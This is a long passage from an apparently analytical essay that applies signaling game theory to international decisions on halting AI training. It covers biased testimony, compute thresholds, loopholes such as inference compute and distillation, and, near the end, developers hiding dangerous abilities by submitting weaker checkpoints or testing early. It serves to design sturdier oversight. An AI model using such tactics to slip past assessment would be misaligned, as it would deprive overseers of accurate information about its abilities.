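Vagueness hurts the biased party as well. Its average loss is the remaining variance plus b², which comes to 0.018 when b is 0.05. If it could commit to always telling the truth, it would lose only b², or 0.0025. So before a state knows how dangerous its models are, it should want a way to commit itself to honest reporting. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015), in *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria*, prove that a sender who commits first to a rule for reporting will choose one that reveals everything. Without that commitment, the state will want to misreport once it sees an unfavorable result.

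A worse outcome, which economists call babbling, is also possible. If the assessor ignores every claim, states have no reason to choose their claims with care, and the assessor is then right to ignore them. This equilibrium always exists, even when interests are close. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium instead, and under quadratic losses both sides prefer it. That expectation may be optimistic for two governments that each begin by assuming the other is lying. The theory doesn't explain how they could get from babbling to the better equilibrium.

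Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the 1982 article's proof that these interval equilibria exist, but their *Corrigendum* gives a correct proof of the same theorem.

### When the only choice is to halt or not

Most proposed halts are all-or-nothing, so the assessor cannot choose a response of 0.3. Suppose that it orders a halt if the average danger, given everything it has heard, is at least 0.6. With no information, the average is 0.5, so it does not order a halt. Suppose also that a wrong decision costs $10 million for every hundredth by which the true danger lies on the wrong side of 0.6. Failing to halt a model whose danger is 0.7 then costs $100 million. An assessor that never orders a halt loses $80 million on average.

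A developer state might accept a halt only if the danger were above 0.8. It admits danger in those cases and denies it in all others. The average danger is 0.9 when it admits danger, so the assessor halts training, and 0.4 when it denies danger, so the assessor lets training continue. The assessor knows the denial is slanted but has no better option than to act on it. Training therefore continues for every model with danger between 0.6 and 0.8, which is half of the models that should have triggered a halt.

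A rival with the opposite interest raises the alarm whenever the danger is above 0.3. The average danger when it does so is 0.65, which is enough for a halt, so the assessor is right to act on the alarm. About 43% of these alarms are still false, because they are raised about models with a danger between 0.3 and 0.6.

A greedier rival raises the alarm whenever the danger is above 0.1. Its alarm implies an average danger of only 0.55, so the assessor ignores it. Adding that the danger is really serious this time doesn't help, because if those words produced a halt, the rival would use them every time the danger was above 0.1.

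| Sender | Claims danger above | Average danger when it does | Assessor's reaction | Average cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer state | 0.8 | 0.90 | Halts | $20 million, all missed triggers |
| Moderate rival | 0.3 | 0.65 | Halts | $45 million, all false triggers |
| Extreme rival | 0.1 | 0.55 | Ignores the alarm | $80 million, all missed triggers |

The rival's limit is 0.2. If it raises the alarm at any lower level of danger, it loses all its influence. It would do better to hold back a little, but it can't credibly promise to, because it would want to break that promise whenever the danger was 0.15.

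Smith concludes from a similar yes-or-no decision that a sender can push the decision in its favour when the receiver, here the assessor, has only a few options, but not when the receiver can choose any response. In Crawford and Sobel's original model, the assessor's average response equals the average danger however biased the sender is, so slanted claims make the assessor less accurate without shifting its response on average. In the yes-or-no case, the sender does get more of what it wants. This is a reason to allow responses between doing nothing and a full halt, such as slower training or closer monitoring.

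But a sender with a bias of 0.3 can convey nothing to an assessor that is free to choose any response, because the sender would always exaggerate. The same sender is still informative in Smith's yes-or-no version, because it only has to convey one bit and it agrees with the assessor about the extreme cases. A graduated scale works better with parties whose interests are fairly close to the assessor's, but a yes-or-no choice may get more information from badly biased ones.

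### Which side has to persuade the assessor

In these examples the assessor does nothing by default, so the developer has an easier task than its rival. The rival has to change the assessor's mind, while the developer's denial only has to leave it unchanged.

The position reverses if the assessor halts by default. In the first section's example, a halt made sense for the world as a whole above a 9% probability of danger, but for the developer only above 50%. Suppose that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that only the developer knows it. The developer will say "safe" whenever the probability is below 50%. The assessor will therefore take "safe" to mean a 25% probability on average, which is above 9%, and order the halt anyway. Since its claim doesn't change the decision, the developer has to offer something the assessor can check to get training approved.

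The burden of proof determines whose unsupported claims matter. Putting it on the developer is a good way to make the developer produce real evidence, but it also helps a rival that wants a halt, since the rival can get one by staying silent.

### Hearing both sides

An assessor will usually hear from more than one party. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision maker who consults two experts one after the other, each of whom knows the truth. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

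This suggests that, in a decision about a halt, a second company that also wants to keep training adds little to the first company's testimony, at least about facts they both know. An assessor that wants more testimony should look for a party that favors a halt. Two developers may know different things about different models, though, in which case both are worth hearing.

When the assessor hears from both the developer state and the moderate rival in the table, both say the model is safe if the danger is below 0.3 and dangerous if it is above 0.8. Between those values, the rival says the model is dangerous and the developer says it is safe, so the assessor learns that the danger averages 0.55. That is below 0.6, so the assessor does not halt training. The rival has given the assessor true information, but the decision is the same as it would have been after hearing the developer alone.

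The rival's testimony becomes valuable once the assessor can run a test of its own. Suppose a test reveals the true danger and costs $30 million, including staff and delay. If the assessor has only the developer's denial, the danger could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. One model in four in that range should be halted, and missing one costs $100 million on average, so a test saves $25 million on average, less than it costs. If the rival disagrees with the developer, the danger must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. Two models in five in that range should be halted, so a test saves $40 million on average and is worth running. If both sides agree, the assessor doesn't need to test.

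The extreme rival is less helpful here too, because it disagrees with the developer everywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. A test when they disagree saves only about $29 million, slightly less than it costs. But if even a state that raises the alarm at 0.1 has no complaint, the assessor can safely assign its testers elsewhere.

Two things could spoil this arrangement. Tests are a nuisance to the developer, so a rival may raise the alarm just to trigger one. If complaining has no consequences for the rival, it will complain about everything, and its complaints will stop narrowing the range. The assessor's own testing may also change what the parties tell it. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) models a decision maker with some imperfect information of its own and finds that this may make the expert's messages less informative. One plausible reason is that an expert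 who expects the decision maker to average its claim with other evidence has to exaggerate more to have the same effect. An assessor can still test, but it should not assume that test results simply add to what it was already learning from the parties.

### Asking each party the right question

An assessor who must judge several kinds of danger can in principle learn everything two biased parties know by asking each only about the matter on which it has no reason to lie. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that this is generally possible when the question has more than one dimension, however large the conflict of interest.

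Suppose a model may be dangerous in biology and in hacking, and the assessor can restrict each use separately. The developer sells to drug companies and wants looser rules on biology, but it has no wish to distort the rules on hacking. A rival state fears the model's hacking ability and wants those rules tighter, but it doesn't care about biology. The assessor should ask the developer about hacking and the rival about biology. Each is willing to answer truthfully, and together their answers cover both dangers.

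As Wolitzky states it, Battaglini's condition is that the two biases must not lie along the same line. Parties that want exactly opposite things fail it. If the developer wants looser restrictions on everything, and the rival wants tighter restrictions on everything in the same proportions, there is no question on which either is neutral. This exception matters for AI because a leader and a follower arguing about whether one halt should begin are close to that case. Separate findings for separate abilities, each with its own consequences, would at least give the assessor a chance to find questions on which the parties' interests don't directly conflict.

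Even then, the parties may not be fully honest. Wolitzky describes a result by Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showing that Battaglini's conclusion often fails when the range of possible responses is limited, because a party can slant its answer on one question to get more of what it wants on the other. Restrictions on training are limited in this way, since an assessor can't do more than stop all training. Wolitzky adds that partial honesty from several parties is more realistic and that economists have done little work on it.

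Another way to get the truth from two parties is to threaten both of them. If their reports match, the assessor acts on them. If they differ, it does something both parties hate, such as halting both countries' training. Each party then tells the truth as long as it expects the other to. In theory this works even when there is only one question, provided that such a response exists and the assessor could reasonably choose it. In practice it is fragile, because two honest laboratories can easily disagree about the same model, and a rule that punished them for it would be hard to defend. Battaglini tested the idea by giving each party a tiny chance of being mistaken, and found that full honesty broke down when the biases were large and there was only one question.

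A rival that wants action in every case can still give useful information by comparing cases. Wolitzky illustrates this with Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh's example of a seller of two goods, which adapts easily. Suppose an assessor has time to inspect one of two models, each with a danger anywhere from 0 to 1. It will inspect if the expected danger exceeds the cost of inspecting, which also varies from 0 to 1 and which only the assessor knows. The rival wants an inspection and doesn't care which model the assessor picks. It can credibly name the more dangerous model because it gains equally from either answer, though it couldn't credibly claim that both are terrible. The expected danger of the model it names is 2/3 rather than 1/2, so the chance of an inspection rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both the rival and the assessor are better off.

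Wolitzky doubts that this is robust, and the doubt is fairly strong here because a real rival would care at least slightly which model the assessor inspected. It would probably name the one whose delay would hurt its competitor the most.

### One statement for two audiences

Sometimes a developer has to persuade two audiences and wants them to believe opposite things. Smith discusses a model by Frank Gigler in which a firm knows how strong demand for its product will be. It wants investors to think demand is high, so that its shares sell for more, and its competitor to think demand is low, so that the competitor produces less. Neither learns anything from a private message, since each knows what the firm wants it to believe, but they can learn from a public statement, because any exaggeration that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other.

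AI developers want investors and customers to believe that a new model is extremely capable, but they want an assessor to believe that it is far below any threshold. An assessor should therefore give more weight to what a developer says in public than to what it says in a closed meeting, and should ask about any difference between the two. This works best for abilities that are both valuable and dangerous, such as finding software flaws or automating AI research. It will not help much with biological weapons, because no developer wants to advertise that its model can help build them.

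### Go-betweens and binding rules

A neutral body between the parties and the decision maker could help, though how much depends on whether its decisions are binding. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares the main options within Crawford and Sobel's model. A mediator hears the informed party in private and recommends a response that the decision maker can reject, whereas an arbitrator's recommendation is binding.

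The mediator can help only by adding randomness. The informed party could pass on or summarise its information without a mediator, but it runs less risk by being frank if the mediator sometimes scrambles the message. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea to a story by Roger Myerson about a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. When no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this uncertainty makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would not have helped.

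A second round of conversation helps only slightly when the conflict is mild. With a bias of 0.1, a single claim leaves a variance of 0.0308. Wolitzky describes a two-round conversation, devised by Krishna and Morgan, in which the sender says whether the danger is above 0.2 and can then say more only if a lottery allows it. This reduces the variance to 0.0300. According to Goltsman and colleagues, no mediator can do better at that level of conflict.

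| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 | Assessor's average loss |
|---|---|
| No communication | 0.0833 |
| One unchecked claim | 0.0308 |
| Best possible mediator | 0.0300 |
| Best binding rule | 0.0087 |

A binding rule does far better. The best one lets the informed party pick any response it likes within a limit. For a rival with a bias of 0.1, the limit is a maximum of 0.9. For a developer state, it would be a minimum of 0.1, so the developer must accept at least that much restriction but can choose how much more to accept. It will always choose slightly too little, but it will use everything it knows. With a bias of 0.25, where claims alone are worthless, such a rule still halves the assessor's loss. Once the bias passes 0.5, neither mediation nor arbitration helps.

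The assessor has to accept the developer's choice, which is difficult. When a developer chooses a restriction of 0.6, the assessor can infer that the danger is really 0.7 and will want a stricter restriction. If the developer expects the assessor to impose one, it will no longer choose the restriction it actually prefers. Letting the developer choose also doesn't help when the decision is yes or no, because training then just stops at 0.8 instead of 0.6.

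Binding rules are even harder to impose on states. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) applies this kind of theory to international conflicts and starts from the fact that an arbitrator usually can't enforce its decisions there. An AI assessor would face the same problem with the United States or China, because it could recommend a halt, but a government that disliked the recommendation would have to carry it out. For these two states, which matter most, the realistic comparison is therefore between the middle rows of the table, which are almost identical. On this evidence, a neutral go-between will not get much more truth from a party that is free to lie, though it may be valuable for other reasons, such as protecting secrets.

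### What people do in the laboratory

In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model with laboratory subjects and found that people were more honest than it predicts. Senders' messages revealed more about the truth than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Average payoffs were still very close to the prediction.

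Later experiments have mostly agreed. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews about 25 years of them. People do convey less information as their interests diverge, which is the theory's main practical prediction, but the neat intervals it predicts hardly ever appear. Senders tend to add something to the true number, and a receiver who knows this can subtract it and recover more information than the theory allows. Crawford and Sobel objected that senders would respond to this correction by exaggerating more, but laboratory subjects often don't.

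An assessor could take some comfort, but probably not much, from experiments in which people are more honest than theory predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had the same Taiwanese subjects play a game from an earlier experiment, with five possible states of the world, and a simplified version with three. They again found more honesty than the theory predicts, and sorted the players by how many steps ahead they seemed to reason. Play in the simpler game came closer to the theory. If some of the extra honesty comes from people not having thought the game through, governments and large companies should show less of it. They have lawyers, more time to plan and far more at stake, and deciding whether to admit that a model has crossed a threshold is a very simple game.

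Some of the honesty may also come from a dislike of lying, which could survive in an institution. An engineer who has to sign a false report may refuse even when the company would profit from it. Blume and colleagues describe work by Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani in which lying makes senders worse off or some receivers are gullible. If the scale has no upper end, senders inflate their claims, but the claims still reveal the truth. This looks rather like what laboratory subjects do. Requiring named people to sign a developer's claims would be an easy way to make them more reluctant to lie.

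### Unknown motives and repeated dealings

The worked examples assume that the assessor knows each party's bias, but often the assessor won't. As the timing argument showed, a state may want an early or a late halt depending on whether it privately expects the gap to grow or shrink, so the assessor may not even know which way the state leans.

This uncertainty can lead the assessor to ignore a party it should listen to. Suppose the assessor can't tell whether an accusing state is the moderate rival, which raises the alarm when the danger is above 0.3, or the extreme one, which raises it above 0.1, and considers both equally likely. An alarm from this state implies an average danger of about 0.594. This is just under the 0.6 the assessor requires to act, so it ignores the alarm, although it would have acted on the same alarm from a rival it knew to be moderate. The moderate state then has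 a good reason to let others check its motives, for example by saying in advance which halts it would itself accept.

Suspicion of bias mainly weakens the credibility of claims that suit the suspected motive. Blume and colleagues report that John Morgan and Phillip Stocken studied a sender who may or may not want to push the receiver's response up. An unbiased sender can still report low values exactly, because someone trying to inflate the response would never make such a claim. By the same logic, an assessor can believe a suspected alarmist who calls a model harmless, or a suspected optimist who calls their own model dangerous.

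Repeated dealings can make parties more honest, because a party that will report on dozens of models over several years may not want to lose its credibility over a minor model. Smith notes that modelling this properly requires some senders who are honest by nature, whom the others can imitate. Blume and colleagues summarise a variant by Wojciech Olszewski in which a sender who cares enough about seeming honest reveals everything.

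Reputation will probably do less to keep parties honest in a halt decision, for two reasons. First, it restrains only a party that needs the assessor's trust. If the assessor does nothing by default, a developer state with no credibility left still gets what it wants, unless the assessor responds to distrust with more testing. A rival has more reason to protect its reputation because it needs the assessor to believe it. Second, a state gains the most from risking its reputation when the stakes are highest. It could report accurately on ten ordinary models and then lie about the one that would give it a decisive lead, and the accurate reports would make that lie more convincing.

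The parties may also know less than Crawford and Sobel's model assumes. Its sender knows the danger exactly, but a developer with a new AI system has test results that may understate what it can do, and a rival state may have little more than public reports and guesses. Agreement between opposed parties makes testing unnecessary only if both know the truth. If the developer's tests missed an ability and the rival never saw the system, both can sincerely call it safe and be wrong. An assessor should therefore test some systems that nobody has complained about.

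## Wording the threshold and the test to favour one side

Negotiators have to decide what an assessor will measure long before it hears any testimony. A threshold can apply the same wording to every state and still restrict mainly one of them, because states build strong models in different ways. One may have the most chips, while another has algorithms that get more out of each chip. A third may release its models' weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them.

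The table shows which side each of six drafting choices usually favours. A state can hold more than one of these positions, so it may want some of this wording and oppose the rest.

| Wording | Gains most | Loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute instead of measured ability | State with efficient algorithms | State rich in chips |
| No count of computing done after training | State rich in chips | State short of chips |
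| No extra charge for learning from another model's outputs | Follower with efficient algorithms | State whose models others copy |
| Lower limit for open-weight models | State that keeps its weights secret | State that releases its weights |
| Exemption for military models | State rich in chips | State with no chips to spare |
| Exemption for existing models | State rich in chips, which has trained the most large models | State that was about to catch up |

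### Computing power or measured ability

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires advance approval for runs above 10²². MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits compute. MIRI would rather limit ability directly, but nobody can know what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. Developers can estimate compute before a run starts, and inspectors can check it from outside by monitoring chips.

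The numbers are cautious guesses, and MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff. A run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1 million and use about a quarter of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The lower limit of 10²² operations is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach it and 730 days to reach 10²⁴.

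A limit on training compute has safety and inspection reasons behind it, but it also redistributes power. Suppose state A has ten times as many chips as state B, and B's algorithms are three times as efficient. With no limit, A can use ten units of compute and B the equivalent of three, so A's best model is about three times ahead. If a treaty holds both to one unit, A has one and B still has the equivalent of three, so the same rule for both puts B ahead. A threshold on measured ability would stop both at the same level, however they reached it.

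MIRI's draft removes much of B's advantage by limiting monitored runs to a list of approved techniques. Before a run starts, the state must also show inspectors all its training code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run. A state with secret, efficient methods would therefore have to reveal them or stop using them in large runs. This makes the limit more equal, but such a state is unlikely to see it as neutral.

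Drafters must also choose how to count operations. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with 8-bit ones, which are less precise but take less computation. If an 8-bit operation counted as half an operation, a state whose chips were good at 8-bit work could do twice as much training before reaching the threshold. The draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full one.

A fixed limit also loosens with time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. This helps whoever improves algorithms fastest. An early draft of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed the problem by covering any model reasonably expected to perform as well as one trained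 with 10²⁶ operations in 2024 (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The final bill dropped this wording, which treats efficient and wasteful developers alike but requires somebody to judge the performance.

Readers of the forum LessWrong, where MIRI also posted its reasons, raised two good objections. The first is that governments may dismiss the limit as extreme, because it is a tenth of the EU's line for models with systemic risk and a hundredth of California's current line for a "frontier" model. The second is that the limit may be far too high. If 10²⁰ operations were enough for superintelligence, one H100 could do the training in little more than a day, and no inspector could stop it. MIRI can fairly answer the first objection, which is about politics, by saying that it was trying to work out what would be safe. The second is more serious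 because it applies to any compute limit.

### What the count leaves out

A developer can often make up for less training by using more inference compute, which is the computing a finished model does on each task, for example to reason at greater length or try many answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, a much larger increase can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code account for inference compute.

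Leaving inference out favours the state with the most chips. Under MIRI's limit, that state could train a permitted model and then use its idle chips to spend far more computing on each task than a rival with fewer chips could. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that any measure of performance should include inference because developers can trade it off against training. Such a rule is hard to write, though. A harmless chatbot with millions of users needs far more computing in total than a dangerous model that works on one weapon design, so the rule would have to count computing per task. If the weights are public, strangers do much of that computing on their own machines, and no state can report it.

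Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, raises a similar problem. The EU counts it. SB 1047 would apparently have counted it only if the starting model was already above the threshold, so a developer could have started just below and kept going. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one go or in total. They derive this from a standard scaling law, in which a model's error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so a real improvement should be about 2%, and

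0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

which means 14.4% more compute. This is a reasonable way to leave small adjustments alone, but they concede that some methods have produced large gains with 1% of the original compute or less.

The most contentious rule would concern distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older, usually larger one. American companies complain that Chinese competitors do this with American models. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of up to ten. If regulators applied the full factor, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10²³ operations would count as using 2 × 10²⁴, which is over MIRI's limit and therefore banned under the agreement. Those ahead in AI would defend this as closing a loophole, while those behind would object, also with some reason, that it makes catching up harder. In one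 comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a saving of only 2.5 times, so multiplying their compute by ten would overcount it by a factor of four. All these estimates rely on experiments done for other purposes, so negotiators have plenty of room to pick the number that suits them.

### Existing, open and military models

MIRI's draft lets people keep using models trained before the agreement, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many of their weights are public, so nobody could recall them. The draft instead bans further training of these models above 10²³ operations. MIRI judged in 2025 that the existing models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and negotiators would have to make that judgement again for much stronger models.

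An exemption for models trained before the agreement starts gives every developer a reason to finish its biggest run first. The developer gains most by keeping the resulting model secret, since rivals could also use a public one. If the agreement also fails to restrict distillation, the owner of a strong secret model could use it to train small, permitted models.

There are good safety reasons to set a lower limit for open-weight models. A developer can't withdraw weights once they are public, and Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. But such a rule would fall much more heavily on Chinese companies such as DeepSeek that compete by releasing their weights than on American companies that keep theirs secret and sell access. A fair version would apply the same standard to closed models whose weights are easy to steal.

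A military exemption would probably do the most damage. Scher and colleagues suggest exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but list none for defence. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. In a halt, a similar exemption would let a government continue its largest training run by moving it to the defence ministry, even though a general model has the same abilities whoever ordered it. The state with the most chips would gain most, because it could run a large military programme and still leave enough chips for its companies, while its rival would have to assume that the programme existed.

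### What the experts thought

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute (an average of 0.28), and next most about using capability thresholds to help decide whether to pause development (0.50). They agreed much more strongly that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds (1.54).

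Respondents from private companies leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for closer scrutiny (an average of −0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79). Private-company respondents also leaned against separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), which the others favoured (0.52).

This result fits with people favouring wording that spared their employers, but the survey can't show that they did. People at AI companies may instead know more ways around a compute limit. Only about a fifth of those who stated their sector worked in private companies, so a few answers could have moved the averages. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds were desirable. The survey is better evidence that experts hadn't agreed on the wording than of what the wording should be.

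### How the author of a test can steer the result

A threshold on measured ability needs a test, and a party can gain a great deal by writing that test, even if everyone reports the results honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must tell the judge everything the investigation finds. The same reasoning applies to a rival that designs the test used to decide on a halt. Unlike the senders in cheap-talk models, the rival needs no private knowledge of the AI being tested.

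Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 0.3 probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and the assessor halts training if the probability reaches 0.5. With no test, it never halts. With a perfect test, it halts 30% of the time. The rival wants a halt in every case, so it designs a test that always flags a real crossing and also flags three in seven safe models. The chance of a flag is

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

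Half of the flagged models have crossed the threshold, so a flag raises the probability that a model has crossed it to exactly 0.5, and the assessor halts. The rival gets its halt 60% of the time, twice as often as with a perfect test. The assessor knows the rival designed the test to get more halts, but it still does best by acting on the result.

The rival's test makes the assessor no more accurate overall. Never halting would have been right 70% of the time and missed every real crossing. The rival's test is also right 70% of the time, but all its mistakes are false triggers. The rival could still truthfully advertise a test that never misses a dangerous model. It could get this result by setting a low pass mark or by testing knowledge that many harmless models also have.

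If p is the initial probability and t is the level at which the assessor halts, the rival can get a halt with probability p/t whenever p is below t. This chance falls as the assessor sets t higher.

| Assessor halts at | Safe models the rival's test flags | Chance of a halt | Share of halts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 in 7 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1 in 7 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 1 in 21 | 33% | 10% |

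Robertson reaches a similar result for a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent, but only if the prosecutor knows exactly how strong that dislike is. A demanding standard helps the developer, however, because training continues even if the test is useless and leaves the probability at 0.3.

A low threshold for halting, such as the one-in-eleven chance of danger in the first section's example, limits what the developer can gain by choosing the test. The test that most favours the developer clears every safe model and 7 in 30 of the dangerous ones. Training then continues 77% of the time, compared with 70% under a perfect test, and a cleared model still has one chance in eleven of being dangerous.

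Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes that the assessor knows how often the test is wrong. That is optimistic for dangerous AI abilities, because nobody can check a test against a large collection of AI systems known to have crossed the threshold. A rival could then understate the test's false alarms and do better than 60%. The model also assumes that the rival can't alter the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* shows that reports persuade less when the party that commissioned them may also have influenced what they say. A clever rival would therefore let a neutral laboratory run its test, but honest testers would not remove the bias in the test's design.

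Two changes would remove most of the rival's advantage from writing the test. The assessor could order a second test, written by somebody else, whenever the first one flags a model. If the second test were perfect, halts would fall back to 30%. The assessor could also respond in proportion to the probability of danger, which would keep the average response the same whatever test the rival wrote, as it does with slanted claims.

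### Ships built to fit a treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an example of what happens when states know exactly where a threshold is. It limited the total battleship tonnage of five powers, with Britain, the United States and Japan held to a ratio of 5:5:3. A new warship counted as a "capital ship", the class that included battleships, if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. States could build as many cruisers as they liked within those limits.

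The categories came out of bargaining over particular ships. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans wanted it to scrap. In exchange, the treaty (reproduced by ibiblio) let the United States finish two battleships already under construction and Britain build two new ones. The cruiser limit was based on Britain's existing *Hawkins* class, according to Naval Gazing (2018).

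Japan accepted a lower naval limit than the United States partly because it understood that the United States could build ships fastest. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the limits would also reduce the American fleet. A state with fewer chips could support a compute limit for the same reason, since the limit most constrains the state that could otherwise build the most.

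Designers soon made the most of what the treaty allowed. *Dodging the Treaty*, a December 1924 newspaper report preserved in Papers Past, described a design for a 10,000-ton ship that could fire 2,246 pounds of shells at once, compared with about 600 for a wartime light cruiser. The United States was planning eight powerful new cruisers, and Japan and France six each. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) criticised the conference for creating a type of ship that every navy needed, though European navies had found no use for it in the war.

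The drafters foresaw some tricks, and limited the guns on aircraft carriers so that nobody could add a flight deck to a battleship and call it a carrier. But carriers under 10,000 tons did not count towards the carrier limits, and Japan designed one to use this exemption. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows that the exemption was removed in 1930 by a new definition that covered carriers of any size.

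The treaty still stopped most battleship building for more than a decade, which was its main purpose. A 10,000-ton cruiser was a nuisance, but it could not defeat a battleship. By contrast, an AI model just under a compute limit may be as dangerous as one well above it if its developer has better algorithms or uses more compute to run it. Loopholes like those the naval powers tolerated for eight years might therefore defeat a halt on AI training within a year.

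### Several measures and regular revision

One response is to stop relying on a single number. Experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey broadly agreed that different thresholds should use different measures (1.13), and Ansari sees training compute as a useful first screen. A treaty could use compute to decide which models to examine and measured ability to decide whether to halt. This would halt fewer harmless models, but a dangerous model under the compute limit would never be examined.

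When a halt decision uses two ability tests, someone must decide whether a flag from one is enough or both must flag the model. Suppose each test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one flag is enough, the assessor catches 99% of dangerous models but also stops 36% of safe ones. If both are required, the assessor stops only 4% of safe models but catches only 81% of dangerous ones. A rival will want the first rule and a developer the second. Real tests tend to share blind spots, so adding a second test will usually help less than in this example.

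Regular revision would keep a compute limit from loosening as training becomes more efficient. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body can change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country can restore the old limits by withholding approval. A fixed annual cut would be harder to block, but the parties would fight over its size. If one side persuaded the others that efficiency doubles each year when it triples, the limit after three years would be more than three times too high.

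*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using capability tests to make these adjustments. Compute would remain the trigger, and an expert panel would revise the limit when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. This is sensible because a disputed test would move the limit a little instead of starting or preventing a halt. But a developer that published an efficient model would lower the limit for itself, so it might keep the discovery secret.

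Negotiators could also settle the wording before anyone knows whom it will catch, as with tests registered in advance. This works less well for compute limits, where the winners will always be predictable because governments know roughly how many chips they have, just as every delegation at the Washington Naval Conference knew which ships it had. It is much harder to predict which state will first build a model with an ability that no current model approaches, so the parties might agree on a fair test for that ability if they do so early.

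### The case for vague wording

Negotiators may reply that they can't always insist on precise wording, since states sometimes sign only because each can read the text in its own way. Karnofsky makes a related argument that if companies had thoroughly researched every threshold, test and safeguard before adopting safety policies, they might have waited for years while models became more dangerous. Vague thresholds also do little harm at first, because a model that fails easy tests is far below the threshold on almost any reading.

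A vaguely worded threshold is also harder to design around than a precise one. Naval architects could design a ship of exactly 10,000 tons because the treaty gave them the number, but a developer can't so easily build a model that gives just less than "substantial" help with a biological weapon.

But the vagueness starts to matter just when a halt becomes likely. As models improve, easy tests stop being reassuring, and Karnofsky accepts that vague thresholds then leave a lot of room for interpretation in designing harder tests. This postpones the argument until the parties know which model is at stake, when they are least likely to be fair. Precise numbers narrow the argument, though the American-Soviet dispute over measuring nuclear test yields showed that they don't always end it.

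It is therefore reasonable to accept vague wording to reach an agreement if the parties also decide who will interpret it and when they must make it more precise. The EU's AI Act comes close to this. It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them, and lets the European Commission change the number or designate other models. This depends on companies accepting the Commission's authority. The United States and China have no such authority over them, so they would have to settle more of the wording themselves before signing.

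## Choosing which models and training runs get tested

A fair threshold and a good test reveal nothing about a model that nobody submits for testing. The assessor starts from what the developer declares, and the developer usually knows much better than anyone else which of its models is the most dangerous. Lying in a declaration is risky because an inspector or a former employee may later prove it, but a developer can often hide just as much without making a false statement.

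### Misleading without lying

A training run produces a series of saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, and developers train some of these further for particular jobs. A developer could submit a small version for testing, or one with unusually strict safeguards, and let the assessor assume that the result holds for all the other versions.

A developer could also time the test to suit itself. Frontier models first learn from enormous amounts of text, then go through further training that teaches them to reason, use tools and carry out long tasks. Much of their practical ability comes from this later training, so a developer that tests early can honestly report a low score for a model it is about to make much stronger.

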